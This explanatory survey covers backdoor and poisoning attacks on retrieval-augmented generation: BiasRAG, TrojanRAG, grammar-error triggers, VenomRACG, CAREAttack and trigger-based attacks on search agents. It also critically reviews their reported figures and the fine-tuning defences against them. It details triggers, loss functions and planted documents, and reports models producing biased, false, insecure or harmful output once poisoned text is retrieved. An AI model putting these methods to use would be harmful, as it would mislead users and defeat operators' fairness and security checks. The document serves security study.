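| Question answering | PoisonedRAG | 39.60% | 24.02% | 76.19% |
| Question answering | TrojanRAG | 45.34% | 27.44% | 63.05% |
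| Question answering | BiasRAG | 75.09% | 12.67% | 15.19% |

BiasRAG had the highest success rate on the target group in both tasks and the lowest rates elsewhere. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs, which was less than 2.5 percentage points for BiasRAG in every column.

The clean rate of 22.02% is less impressive than it looks beside the other two attacks' rates. By the study's definition, it means that a poisoned system given 100 ordinary requests about the target group would produce about 22 more answers with a listed word than a clean system would. An operator who compared the two systems on such requests would probably notice the difference, which weakens the claim by Bagwe and colleagues that standard fairness evaluations can't detect the attack.

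The researchers also tested four attributes (religion, gender, age and race), with one target group for each and three kinds of bias: stereotypes, toxic language and derogatory language. Target-group rates were highest for religion, between 83.78% and 88.57%, and ranged from 68.12% to 78.32% for the other attributes. Without the trigger, most of the twelve rates were below 15%, but the rate for derogatory language about the gender target group was 33.22%. In a separate breakdown for religion, the rates for three other religious groups were between 5.80% and 9.56%.

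The planted document reached the top five for 73.5% of triggered queries on religion, 74.6% on gender and 76.0% on race. The religion figure is about ten points below the lowest success rate in the answers, so roughly a tenth of the queries must have produced a listed word without the planted document. The word may have come from other retrieved text or from the language model. The retrieval rate varied by about seven points between runs, so the true gap could be smaller.

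### What each phase contributes

Bagwe and colleagues removed one phase of the attack at a time and repeated the generation test. Removing the first phase leaves a clean encoder with planted documents, and removing the second leaves a poisoned encoder with no planted documents.

| Version | Target group, with trigger | Target group, no trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both phases | 90.05% | 22.02% | 68.03 points |
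| Planted documents only | 59.20% | 49.28% | 9.92 points |
| Poisoned encoder only | 61.29% | 54.14% | 7.15 points |

The researchers call the two phases "synergistic rather than additive", but the target-group rates support this only modestly. If the phases worked independently, with failure rates of 40.8% and 38.7%, together they would be expected to succeed on about 84% of queries (1 − 0.408 × 0.387 = 0.842). The measured rate is about six points higher.

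The trigger's effect is the stronger evidence. It adds 68 points when both phases are used and less than 10 when either is used alone. A small effect makes sense when the attack only plants documents, because a clean encoder gives little weight to a string such as "cf".

The result for the poisoned encoder is harder to explain. Its training was meant to separate triggered queries from ordinary ones, yet the rates of biased answers to the two differ by only 7 points. Adding the planted documents then appears to reduce the rate for ordinary queries from 54.14% to 22.02%. Nothing in the attack's design explains why biased documents would have this effect, and Bagwe and colleagues don't discuss it. The rate for ordinary queries may not measure the same thing in every experiment.

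In the BiasRAG experiments, a simple combination of TrojanRAG and PoisonedRAG reached only 24.7% on the target group. This suggests that the parts of an attack have to fit together, although the original attacks had different goals and the result depends on how well the researchers adapted them. With a retriever that carried no BiasRAG backdoor, the documents from BiasRAG's second phase reached 59.20%, compared with 13.84% for the adapted PoisonedRAG. Much of BiasRAG's advantage over PoisonedRAG may therefore come from documents written for this particular test rather than from the poisoned encoder.

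### Results with other language models

Bagwe and colleagues tested the attack with five language models and found these target-group success rates:

| Language model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.49% | 62.93% | 63.79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.34% | 74.46% | 82.30% |
| GPT-4 | 85.49% | 85.27% | 83.90% |
| LLaMA-2 | 84.20% | 88.61% | 90.14% |
| Vicuna | 90.51% | 94.39% | 93.41% |

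The attack worked on all five models and was least effective on GPT-2, the oldest and weakest, probably because GPT-2 makes less use of retrieved text. The models had instructions to answer from the retrieved text, and a model that follows them well will also do so when an attacker wrote the text. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in all three columns, so the more capable model was not safer here. All five models are now several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently.

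### Figures that disagree

Bagwe and colleagues presented BiasRAG at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2025. Several figures in the preprint disagree with each other, and the most important disagreement concerns how much the attack harms normal performance. The discussion of the ablation puts the loss of utility at less than 0.6%, but every comparison in the tables shows a larger drop:

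| Test | Clean RAG | BiasRAG | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, generation (BOLD) | 85.43% | 83.21% | 2.2 |
| Accuracy, question answering (BBQ) | 78.93% | 71.12% | 7.8 |
| Accuracy, HolisticBias | 81.02% | 73.73% | 7.3 |
| Accuracy, TREC Fair | 79.09% | 70.60% | 8.5 |
| Clean top-five retrieval, religion | 90.22% | 82.19% | 8.0 |
| Clean top-five retrieval, gender | 90.2% | 86.2% | 4.0 |
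| Clean top-five retrieval, race | 92.0% | 85.7% | 6.3 |

Bagwe and colleagues report a figure of 0.6% for BiasRAG, compared with an 8% loss of accuracy for TrojanRAG and PoisonedRAG combined. But BiasRAG loses almost as much accuracy in question answering as the combined attack, so the tables don't support the claim that BiasRAG is much harder to notice.

The 85.43% accuracy reported for generation is also hard to interpret. The study measures accuracy by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer. Two good continuations of the same prompt are seldom identical, so this score would be remarkably high for open-ended text. The researchers may have used a looser rule, but they don't describe one.

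The headline success rate varies too. It is 90.05% in the main results and the ablation table, but 93.41% in the text discussing the ablation. The second figure may be a copying error, since it is also the appendix's result for race with Vicuna. In the main comparison of language models on BOLD, GPT-3.5 has a rate of 78.74%. That comparison may cover only gender, as its discussion implies, but the appendix gives 75.34% for gender with the same model. In the tests of defences and of persistence under fine-tuning, the starting rate is about 59%.

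The breakdown by attribute doesn't explain the headline figure of 90.05% either. The twelve target-group rates average 76.4%, and the highest is 88.57%, so the headline figure can't be an average of them. Bagwe and colleagues don't specify which attribute or kind of bias it covers. Their discussion of the breakdown also gives 72.03% as the rate for gender stereotypes, but the table lists that rate for race and 74.91% for gender.

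The clean rate has a more serious problem. PoisonedRAG's rate is 13.84% when a meaningless string is added to the query and 87.73% without it, although PoisonedRAG has no trigger and the string should make little difference. TrojanRAG's rate is also higher without the string, which is the opposite of how a backdoor should behave. In the fine-tuning test, the clean system has a clean rate of 87.10%, although the study's formula must give zero when a system is compared with itself.

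Bagwe and colleagues sometimes also call this quantity "clean accuracy". The high values are plausible as accuracy scores, but BiasRAG's values in the main table are not, because an accuracy of 22.02% would contradict the 83.21% reported for the same task. The column therefore probably mixes two quantities, which makes the comparison of clean rates between BiasRAG and the two older attacks unreliable.

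The researchers also don't make clear which attacks they compared BiasRAG with. Their appendix says TrojanRAG backdoors the generator. Cheng and colleagues' attack actually backdoors the retriever, as the paper correctly says elsewhere, and leaves the language model unchanged. The appendix also says PoisonedRAG poisons the retriever through training, but the original attack only plants documents. If the experiments followed the appendix, they compared BiasRAG with attacks that differ from the original TrojanRAG and PoisonedRAG.

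The main finding holds despite these disagreements, because in every table BiasRAG's target-group rate is well above those of the other attacks tested alongside it. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence that the attack stays hidden is weaker than the evidence that it works.

### What the success rate counts

The published list of stereotype words has several hundred entries, many of them ordinary adjectives such as "punctual", "tidy", "honest", "helpful", "popular" and "modern". An answer that described a comedian as "witty" would count as biased. The list of derogatory words includes "doctors" and "therapist", and the list of toxic words includes "congrats".

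The rule does not account for how an answer uses a word. "She was never lazy" counts the same as an insult, and so does a sentence in which the listed word describes something other than the group. An answer with one listed word counts as much as an answer with ten. The rule would also miss a prejudiced answer that avoided every listed word, which is a particular weakness when measuring an attack that is supposed to work at the level of meaning.

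Subtracting the clean system's share removes part of this problem, because an ordinary word like "popular" then raises the ASR only if the attack makes it more frequent. But the attacker chooses planted text that increases the use of biased words, so any model that repeats its retrieved text will tend to score as biased. In the paper's example of a stereotyped answer, the model copies most of the planted passage word for word. The ASR is therefore good evidence that planted wording reached the answers, but it doesn't measure how harmful a reader would find those answers.

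Because the clean system's rate is subtracted, a rate of 85.24% for religious stereotypes is possible only if at most 14.76% of the clean answers contained any listed word. This seems low for answers about religion, since the published list includes "religious". Bagwe and colleagues may have scored each test with a shorter list. Their case study uses a few words and phrases specific to the target group, which would measure stereotyping much better than the full list.

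The measure fits question answering even less well. An answer to a BBQ question usually names one of the people described, so it would rarely contain a listed adjective. One of the attack's stated goals for this task is to make the system wrongly answer with the target group more often. The researchers may have counted such answers, but the ASR formula doesn't include them.

No human raters judged the answers, and Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would make their findings more reliable. They withheld the full code because others could use it to do harm, and offer access to verified researchers instead. This is a reasonable precaution for an attack on protected groups, but it means most readers can't rerun the experiments to find out which of the conflicting figures are correct. Publishing the words counted in each test and a sample of scored answers would settle many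 of these questions without making the attack easier to copy.

### Bias in RAG without a poisoned encoder

A RAG system can become less fair without any attacker. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested four language models, including GPT-4o, on three tasks: classifying student records, answering BBQ questions and continuing conversations. They made six versions of each knowledge base, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% unfair documents. A share of 20% was enough to produce biased answers, and fairness generally got worse as the share increased.

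Fairness could fall even when the knowledge base contained no unfair documents. All four models became less fair on the student records, as did the GPT models in several BBQ categories, including age and gender. Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes a model more confident. The models chose "unknown" less often when given documents, and some of the definite answers they gave instead were biased.

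Bias about one subject also affected answers about others. With GPT-4o, answers in the categories related to race became less fair when the knowledge base contained unfair documents about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity, even though all its documents about race were fair. BiasRAG's detailed results for groups other than the target cover only other religions, so they would not show whether a document planted to harm one religious group also affected answers about other subjects, such as nationality.

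By contrast, Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that RAG reduced bias in tests covering more than 13 types of bias and several models and document collections. They suggest that outside documents can counteract stereotypes the model would otherwise rely on. When they asked models to reason step by step, accuracy improved but bias increased.

The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which part of the system is more biased. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a fairly balanced retriever reduced the bias of strongly biased models such as Llama and Qwen. Without documents, Gemma and Mistral often refused to answer, but they refused much less often with retrieval. This resembles the loss of "unknown" answers that Hu and colleagues observed.

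The BiasRAG study compares the compromised system with a clean RAG system, which is the right baseline for measuring an attack. Ordinary retrieval can increase or reduce bias, so a comparison with a language model without retrieval could not have separated the attack's effect from the effect of adding documents.

Mentioning a demographic group can also change the output of a system that nobody has attacked. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added 21 demographic descriptions, covering race, gender, sexual orientation and age, to texts whose sentiment a model had to classify. The descriptions should have made no difference, but they changed the result in up to a third of cases for the three small models tested. Racial descriptions caused most of the changes. Different answers for different groups therefore don't prove that the encoder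 has a backdoor. Oliveira and colleagues also call their measure an "attack success rate", but their study has no attacker, so their figures can't be compared with those for BiasRAG.

An attacker can also make a RAG system more biased by changing only the documents. Tran and colleagues describe one such attack, BRRA, which needs little or no access to the system's internals. The attacker adds plausible but biased documents to the knowledge base, collects the biased answers, and turns them into new documents, so each round can strengthen the bias of the next. The cycle stops when the attacker can no longer add documents, unless the system stores its own answers.

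BRRA doesn't need a poisoned encoder, but it has no trigger, so ordinary users and operators who run fairness tests can encounter the bias. The version of BiasRAG that uses only planted documents gives a rough idea of this trade-off, since its success rate was 59.20% with the trigger and 49.28% without it. Bagwe and colleagues did not include BRRA among their baselines. Comparing BiasRAG with BRRA on the same queries and word lists would be a better test of what the poisoned encoder adds than comparing it with the adapted version of PoisonedRAG.

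## Other backdoored retrievers and their results

Several other attacks put a backdoor in a retriever, and most also need planted documents. They differ from BiasRAG in their triggers and aims, which include false answers and insecure code. A more recent group of attacks uses only documents the victim already has.

### TrojanRAG: several triggers in one retriever

TrojanRAG makes a RAG system give one fixed answer to many different questions. In their experiments on factual questions, Cheng and colleagues chose the answer based on the question word. If the question contained a trigger, the system was meant to answer "Jordan" to any "who" question, "China" to any "where" question and "2024" to any "when" question.

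The knowledge base has to contain text that supports these answers. For Natural Questions, the researchers selected 1,200 training questions, about 2% of the total, and had GPT-4 write five short passages for each question to make the false answer look plausible. For a question about where the next Olympic Games would take place, GPT-4 wrote in one passage that the original host had withdrawn and China had replaced it. The 6,000 passages equaled about 0.12% of the 5.2 million clean ones.

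A language model then condensed each question, its false answer and the passages into a short statement with a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "China will hold the next Olympic Games." Cheng and colleagues call this step knowledge-graph enhancement and used the statements as extra positive examples in training. The step improved retrieval for both triggered and clean queries, probably because each statement contains little besides the link the retriever has to learn.

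The training loss adds one term for each trigger to the ordinary contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on clean queries, $m$ is the number of triggers, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the contrastive loss on queries with the $i$-th trigger. The positives in $\mathcal{L}_i$ are the planted passages, and the negatives are random irrelevant passages. Unlike BiasRAG's target loss, TrojanRAG's loss has no term that pushes the query away from its correct document.

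Because all the associations share the same weights, learning one could disturb another. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of two of the losses, a small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\mathcal{L}_i$ changes $\mathcal{L}_j$ by about $-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$. The change is close to zero when the two gradients are orthogonal (perpendicular). Cheng and colleagues describe their training as orthogonal optimisation, but nothing in the sum above makes the gradients orthogonal. Their proof assumes orthogonal updates and convex losses, but neural network losses generally aren't convex. Their experimental evidence is a plot of compressed embeddings in which queries with different triggers form separate clusters. The plot shows that the encoder distinguishes the triggers, but not that training on one left the others unaffected.

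Cheng and colleagues also report that a trigger trained for one association worked for others, and that triggers outside the original set remained effective. The encoder may therefore have learned to respond to more than a few exact strings. That would give the attacker more triggers to choose from, but it would also make ordinary queries more likely to activate the backdoor.

### What TrojanRAG achieved

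The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the attack could influence an answer only through the retrieved text. Cheng and colleagues tested it with four language models of about seven billion parameters. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared at these rates:

| Language model | Clean RAG | TrojanRAG, rare-string triggers | TrojanRAG, instruction triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
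| Vicuna | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| ChatGLM | 57.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma | 2.5% | 76.5% | 86.0% |

The paper calls this measure exact matching, but an answer counts if it contains the attacker's string anywhere, so an answer that mentioned China only to reject it would count. Every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. The difference between 90.0% and 89.0% would then be two questions, so ordinary instruction phrases worked about as well as rare strings with Vicuna.

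The 57.0% rate at which ChatGLM gave the attacker's answer with a clean system looks wrong. Its rate was 6% to 10% on the other three sets of factual questions, and the other models' rates on this set were at most 5%. If the figure is correct, the attack added only 26.5 points for ChatGLM.

Results varied more on other tasks. With Vicuna and rare strings, the rate was between 74.8% and 80.3% on the other three question sets. With instruction phrases, it fell to 60.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. In text classification with Vicuna and rare strings, the attack produced the attacker's label for 98.7% of film reviews and 86.3% of news items.

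Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect models, which can reason carefully from false passages and still reach the attacker's answer. When Cheng and colleagues asked Vicuna to reason before answering, its rate on Natural Questions with rare strings rose from 90.0% to 96.5%. LLaMA-2's rate with instruction phrases fell from 88.5% to 83.0%, but it rose to 92.5% when the prompt included worked examples.

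Accuracy on clean queries fell by no more than about four percentage points in 46 of the 48 comparisons between TrojanRAG and clean RAG. The largest drop was 11.3 points, for ChatGLM on film reviews. Accuracy sometimes rose, as on Natural Questions with Vicuna and instruction triggers, where it was 43.8% with TrojanRAG and 42.0% with clean RAG.

Two further tests used far more poisoned material. In the one on harmful bias, the attacker's answer appeared 94% of the time on average, but the attacker had poisoned half of the training questions, and the knowledge base held as many planted passages as clean ones.

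The other test measured whether retrieved text could make a model comply with harmful requests. The models refused more than 96% of such requests when asked directly. When the models were given retrieved material and an attacker's trigger, GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of their answers harmful, depending on the model. LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM were more resistant than Vicuna and Gemma. Planted passages outnumbered clean ones by 2.5 to 1 in this test, so it shows the effect such text can have once retrieved but is little evidence of what an attacker could do by planting only a few documents.

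### Triggers that users type by accident

Most of TrojanRAG's triggers are strings or phrases the attacker chooses. Long and colleagues instead used grammatical mistakes, such as a wrong verb form or a missing article, so that ordinary users would activate the backdoor unknowingly. They took the mistakes from essays by English learners in which experts had annotated 27 types of error.

Their attacker tampers with the training data and doesn't need direct access to the model. The researchers added mistakes to both the query and its correct passage in 20% of the training pairs, and left the pairing unchanged. A retriever trained on these pairs learns to match mistakes with mistakes. The attacker then plants passages that contain mistakes, and the retriever ranks them highly for any query that also contains mistakes.

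A simplified version of the pump maker's system illustrates this. The first number in each vector measures how much a text concerns the pump, and the second measures how ungrammatical it is. The manual is at (1, 0), and a planted shoe advertisement full of grammatical mistakes is at (0, 1). A correctly written question about the pump at (2, 0) scores 2 with the manual and 0 with the advertisement. The same question with mistakes might be at (1.5, 2), where it scores 1.5 with the manual and 2 with the advertisement.

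The attack works well only if the document encoder also detects the mistakes. Long and colleagues trained the whole retriever on the poisoned data. The attack would probably be weaker against an operator who kept an older, clean document encoder and trained only the query encoder.

The researchers planted 10,000 passages in a Wikipedia collection of 21 million, or 0.048%. They counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top five:

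| Question set | Clean retriever, correct grammar | Backdoored retriever, correct grammar | Backdoored retriever, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 0.53% | 18.92% |
| WebQuestions | 0.05% | 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.14% | 0.43% | 8.79% |
| TriviaQA | 0.11% | 0.79% | 41.89% |
| SQuAD | 0.20% | 1.46% | 52.22% |

These figures measure only retrieval, since no language model wrote an answer from the planted passages. Most of those passages were ordinary Wikipedia text with added mistakes. The comparison also lacks the clean retriever's rate on ungrammatical queries. The mistakes themselves might cause some of the effect, since they could weaken the match between a query and its correct passage even without a backdoor.

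The choice of training negatives made a large difference. On WebQuestions, the top-five rate was 3.45% when the negatives were other passages from the same batch, and 59.94% when they were passages that BM25 ranked highly. A batch contains other poisoned passages, so a query with mistakes sometimes has an ungrammatical passage among its negatives. Training then pushes the two apart, which weakens the link between mistakes in the query and mistakes in the passage. The BM25 negatives come from clean text, so only the correct passage is ungrammatical, and the retriever can identify it by its mistakes alone.

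Long and colleagues checked this explanation by removing poisoned passages from the batch negatives in a training run that used both kinds of negative, and the rate rose from 10.33% to 50.10%. Karpukhin and colleagues had recommended BM25 negatives because they improve ordinary retrieval, so a developer who follows their advice could make this backdoor stronger. The backdoor would also be easier to notice, because with only BM25 negatives, a planted passage reached the top five for 14.47% of correctly written queries as well.

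The top-five rate also depended on the type of mistake. When only one type served as the trigger, the rate was 20.37% for verb forms, 20.18% for word choice, and 2.22% for prepositions. A wrong preposition changes a sentence only slightly, so it may have little effect on the encoder's output.

In Clop and Teglia's topic-triggered attack, the fixed document contains text written to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions, which Xu and colleagues call a prompt injection. According to *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Clop and Teglia planted the backdoor by compromising the retriever's fine-tuning.

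This design takes less work for the attacker because one document can serve every question on the topic, whereas in TrojanRAG, GPT-4 wrote separate passages for each poisoned question. The instructions don't have to answer the question or look like evidence for a false claim. But the attack fails if the language model treats the retrieved text as information and ignores the commands in it.

### Insecure code from a code retriever

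Programming assistants also use retrieval. Given a request such as "read a file and return its lines", a retriever finds similar code in a knowledge base, and a language model uses that code to write new code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces VenomRACG, an attack on such systems. The attacker aims to make the retriever return code with a security flaw and have the model copy the flaw.

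The trigger is a common word in the request. The researchers tested "given", "file" and "get", each of which appears in 6% to 8% of queries. The planted code contains a matching marker, which is an unusual variable or function name. (The paper calls this marker the trigger and the word in the request the target.) Training on altered examples teaches the retriever to match requests containing the common word with code containing the marker.

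Li and colleagues strengthened this association by putting the marker where it changed the code's embedding most. What the code did then no longer accounted for the match, so the retriever had to learn the direct link between word and marker. For the word "file", planted code reached the top ten for 63.70% of requests with this method, compared with 28.20% when the marker replaced a name with a similar meaning.

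VenomRACG uses one encoder for both queries and code, so the backdoor changes the vectors of both. The victim has to index the knowledge base with the poisoned model. Keeping an existing index and replacing only the query encoder would not reproduce the conditions of this test.

The researchers added 10 pieces of code to a knowledge base of 22,176, an increase of less than 0.05%. For the three trigger words, at least one planted piece reached the top five in 36.64% to 51.29% of requests. Two older attacks on code search never exceeded 4% with the same number of planted pieces.

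The paper's introduction attributes the highest figure, 51.29%, to an attacker who knows the contents of the knowledge base, but the detailed results list it for an attacker who doesn't. With the same trigger word, the attacker who knows the contents reached 36.64%. Knowing the contents helped with the trigger word "file" but not with "given" or "get", so keeping a knowledge base private may offer little protection against this attack.

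The effect on the finished code was smaller than one would expect from the retrieval rates. Without an attack, the judging model found vulnerabilities in 17.56% of GPT-4o's code and 7.56% of DeepSeek-R1's. With VenomRACG, the rates were 29.49% to 41.44% for GPT-4o and 24.41% to 42.21% for DeepSeek-R1.

But the rate without an attack may be too low a baseline for requests with the trigger words. In the tests of BadCode, one of the older attacks, the planted code almost never reached the top ten, yet GPT-4o's code was vulnerable in 20.71% to 26.37% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 18.39% to 22.62%. Requests involving files, for example, may lead to more insecure code even without an attack. Compared with BadCode on the same trigger words, VenomRACG raised the rate of vulnerable code by 4 to 21 percentage points.

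DeepSeek-R1 also classified the code as vulnerable or not, so in half of these tests it classified its own output. Li and colleagues report that its classifications agreed well with those of people. They also found that the backdoored retriever scored slightly higher than the clean one on requests without the trigger word. That comparison excludes the many requests in a normal test set that would contain the word and activate the backdoor.

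### Editing a retriever without retraining it

*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* presents CAREAttack, which directly edits a small number of weights in a published retriever. Researchers developed this kind of editing to change individual facts in language models. CAREAttack calculates the edits from chosen questions, the passages the attacker wants returned for each, and the passages that compete with them. The attacker doesn't need the retriever's original training data.

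In CAREAttack, each chosen question acts as its own trigger. A single edit for many questions can fail because two questions may require opposite changes to the same weights. CAREAttack therefore sorts the questions into groups with few such conflicts, calculates an edit for each group, and combines the edits to reduce the remaining conflicts. A short round of further training then restores normal results for other questions while preserving the attack.

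The study tested 100 chosen questions from each of three datasets and counted how many of the top five passages were the attacker's. On Natural Questions, the average was 2.65 before the edit and 4.93 after it. On MS MARCO it rose from 1.87 to 4.84, while on HotpotQA it was already 4.72 and reached the maximum of 5.00. The unedited retriever already returned many of these passages, and on HotpotQA the average could hardly rise further. The gain of about three passages on MS MARCO is better evidence of what editing can do.

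The attacker can plant the passages in the knowledge base or use ones already there. The attacker has to list the chosen questions in advance, whereas TrojanRAG's triggers can be attached to many questions. DisarmRAG, which Xu and colleagues group with CAREAttack, also targets particular queries. It returns instructions intended to stop the language model from correcting false information.

### Attacks on an unchanged knowledge base

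An attacker who can't add documents to the knowledge base can still use a backdoored retriever to choose which of the victim's own documents are returned. Xu and colleagues tested this on a search agent, where misleading results can affect the agent's later queries and its decision to stop searching, as well as its final answer.

The agent writes its own queries, so a trigger in the user's question could disappear after the first search. In the system Xu and colleagues attacked, however, the retriever receives the original question along with each new query, so the trigger reaches the encoder in every round. The results may not carry over to agents that send only their own rewritten queries.

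The researchers built three attacks from essentially the same loss. Let $x_t$ be the triggered input in search round $t$, $C_t$ a set of candidate passages, and $b_t$ the passage the attacker wants returned. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for a search of $T$ rounds is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{s(x_t,\,b_t)}}{\sum_{d\in C_t}e^{s(x_t,\,d)}}.$$

Training adds this term to an ordinary loss on clean queries. The three attacks differ in how they choose $b_t$. To hide evidence, the attacker picks a passage that the original retriever ranked near the bottom. To keep one document in view, the attacker picks it in every round. To prolong the search, the attacker picks passages that tend to make an agent continue.

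Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The knowledge base was a copy of Wikipedia.

**Hiding evidence.** This test used a separately trained retriever for each of three triggers: the words "author" and "how" and the symbol "##". About 9% of the training examples were poisoned. With the same retriever and questions, adding the trigger lowered the average F1 score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The loss was larger on HotpotQA, where an agent usually has to find and combine several documents. On TriviaQA the score was still between 46.7 and 52.4 with the trigger, probably because the model could answer many questions from memory.

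In individual cases, the agent failed in two ways. When asked who wrote *Empire of the Sun*, it found J. G. Ballard with one search without the trigger, but with the trigger it searched five times, reached the limit and gave no answer. In other cases it stopped early with a wrong answer, such as *Never Say Never Again* instead of *Octopussy* for a question about a James Bond song.

The backdoor also worked on unaltered questions that already contained the word "author". F1 again fell more on HotpotQA (by 30.9 to 34.7 points) than on TriviaQA (by 13.9 to 15.8 points). With E5 on HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 43.3% to 12.2%.

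One attack aimed to make the retriever return the same document, an existing Wikipedia article about Pavia Cathedral in Italy, whenever a question contained the trigger word "author". The article was among the top three results in every search round for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. This happened even though the questions were unrelated to the cathedral and the agent kept changing its queries.

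F1 scores fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. Some wrong answers seem to have come from the article, which mentions Leonardo da Vinci. When asked for the name of the helicopter that carries the US president, the agent searched three times, got the article as the top result each time, and answered "Leonardo da Vinci". An attacker with a real purpose would choose a more useful document, such as an outdated safety instruction or a favourable page about a product. Its effect would depend on whether the agent treated it as relevant.

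The article also appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, while the original retriever never returned it for the same questions. An operator who counted how often each document appeared might notice that an article about an Italian cathedral kept turning up in unrelated searches.

**Prolonging the search.** To find passages that keep an agent searching, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on records of earlier searches. The model learned to distinguish passages an agent saw just before it stopped from those it saw in earlier rounds. They used the model's scores to choose passages for training the retriever. The finished attack does not need the model.

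They trained three versions of the retriever, from low to high intensity. The average number of searches per question was:

| Intensity | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, with trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.15 | 2.50 | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| Medium | 2.20 | 3.28 | 1.49 | 2.56 |
| High | 2.23 | 3.97 | 1.52 | 2.85 |

At high intensity, the trigger increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the amount of text the agent processed by 81% to 87%, so a company paying per token would spend nearly twice as much on these questions. Answers took 80% to 126% longer, and F1 scores fell by 24 to 29 points.

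The attack added fewer than two searches per question on average. The agent was allowed up to 100 searches and never used more than 33. It exceeded its context limit on at most 6 of 1,000 questions. The attack made the agent use substantially more resources but didn't trap it in an endless search.

Some of the extra searching may be a side effect of poor evidence, since the cathedral attack also added about one search per question, although its loss isn't designed to lengthen searches. Choosing passages for their effect on stopping probably lengthens searches further, because the high-intensity version produced longer searches than the cathedral attack on both datasets. But the two tests used different settings, so the difference between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of that choice.

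### What each attack requires

The success rates of these attacks don't form a ranking. TrojanRAG's 90.0% counts answers that contain a chosen string, while the 52.22% of Long and colleagues counts searches that return at least one planted passage. Xu and colleagues report a loss of answer quality, which isn't a success rate at all. Even for one attack the choice of measure matters, as VenomRACG's retrieval and vulnerability rates show. The requirements and effects are easier to compare:

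| Attack | What the attacker must control | What activates it | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG | The retriever's training and planted passages | A rare string or a stock instruction | The attacker's answer appears in the response |
| Long and colleagues' attack | Part of the training data and planted passages | Grammatical mistakes in the query | A planted passage reaches the top results |
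| Clop and Teglia's attack | The retriever's fine-tuning and one document | A topic | The retriever returns instructions aimed at the language model |
| VenomRACG | The retriever's training and a few planted pieces of code | A common word in the request | The language model writes insecure code more often |
| CAREAttack | The retriever's weights, with planting optional | Any question on a list chosen in advance | The attacker's passages fill most of the top five |
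| Hiding evidence | The retriever's weights, with knowledge of the corpus | A word or symbol in the question | Useful passages drop out and answers get worse |
| Returning one document | The retriever's weights, with knowledge of the corpus | A word in the question | One existing document appears in every search round |
| Prolonging the search | The retriever's weights, with knowledge of the corpus and records of similar searches | A trigger in the question | The agent searches longer, costs more and answers worse |

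## Detecting and removing a backdoor in the encoder

An operator who does not trust a downloaded query encoder can retrain it, test it for a backdoor or replace it. Many developers fine-tune a downloaded encoder on their own data anyway, so removing the backdoor would take no extra work if this training also removed it.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Bagwe and colleagues fine-tuned the BiasRAG encoder for 10 and 20 steps and measured target-group success rates of 59.21% and 60.10%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But 20 steps is a very short test. Each step uses one batch, so at the batch size of 16 that the researchers used to train the attack, 20 steps would cover only 320 examples. A developer with a few thousand query–passage pairs would exceed that number early in the first pass through the data.

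The results table has no row for the encoder before fine-tuning, but the text gives a starting rate of 59.20%. The table's clean rates for BiasRAG, 77.12% and 79.71%, are probably mislabeled accuracy scores, like some of the clean rates in the main results. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that 20 steps of fine-tuning did not lower the target-group rate.

Xu and colleagues ran a much longer test on the backdoor that hides evidence when a question contains the word "author". They trained the backdoored E5 retriever on 27,500 clean query–passage pairs for 5 to 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data) and rebuilt the index for each version. Five epochs came to about 540 steps. They also tried pruning, in which they set the 30% of eligible weights closest to zero to exactly zero and then trained the rest in the same way. The average F1 scores were:

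| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, with trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

After each defence, scores with the trigger remained 28 to 30 points below scores without it on HotpotQA and 23 to 24 points below on TriviaQA. A successful repair would bring the two scores close together. These are the best results for each defence, since Xu and colleagues chose the version with the highest score with the trigger. Training for longer did not reliably help.

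On HotpotQA, fine-tuning raised the score on questions without the trigger to 55.51, the same as the uncompromised retriever's. An operator who tested only such questions would have found nothing wrong.

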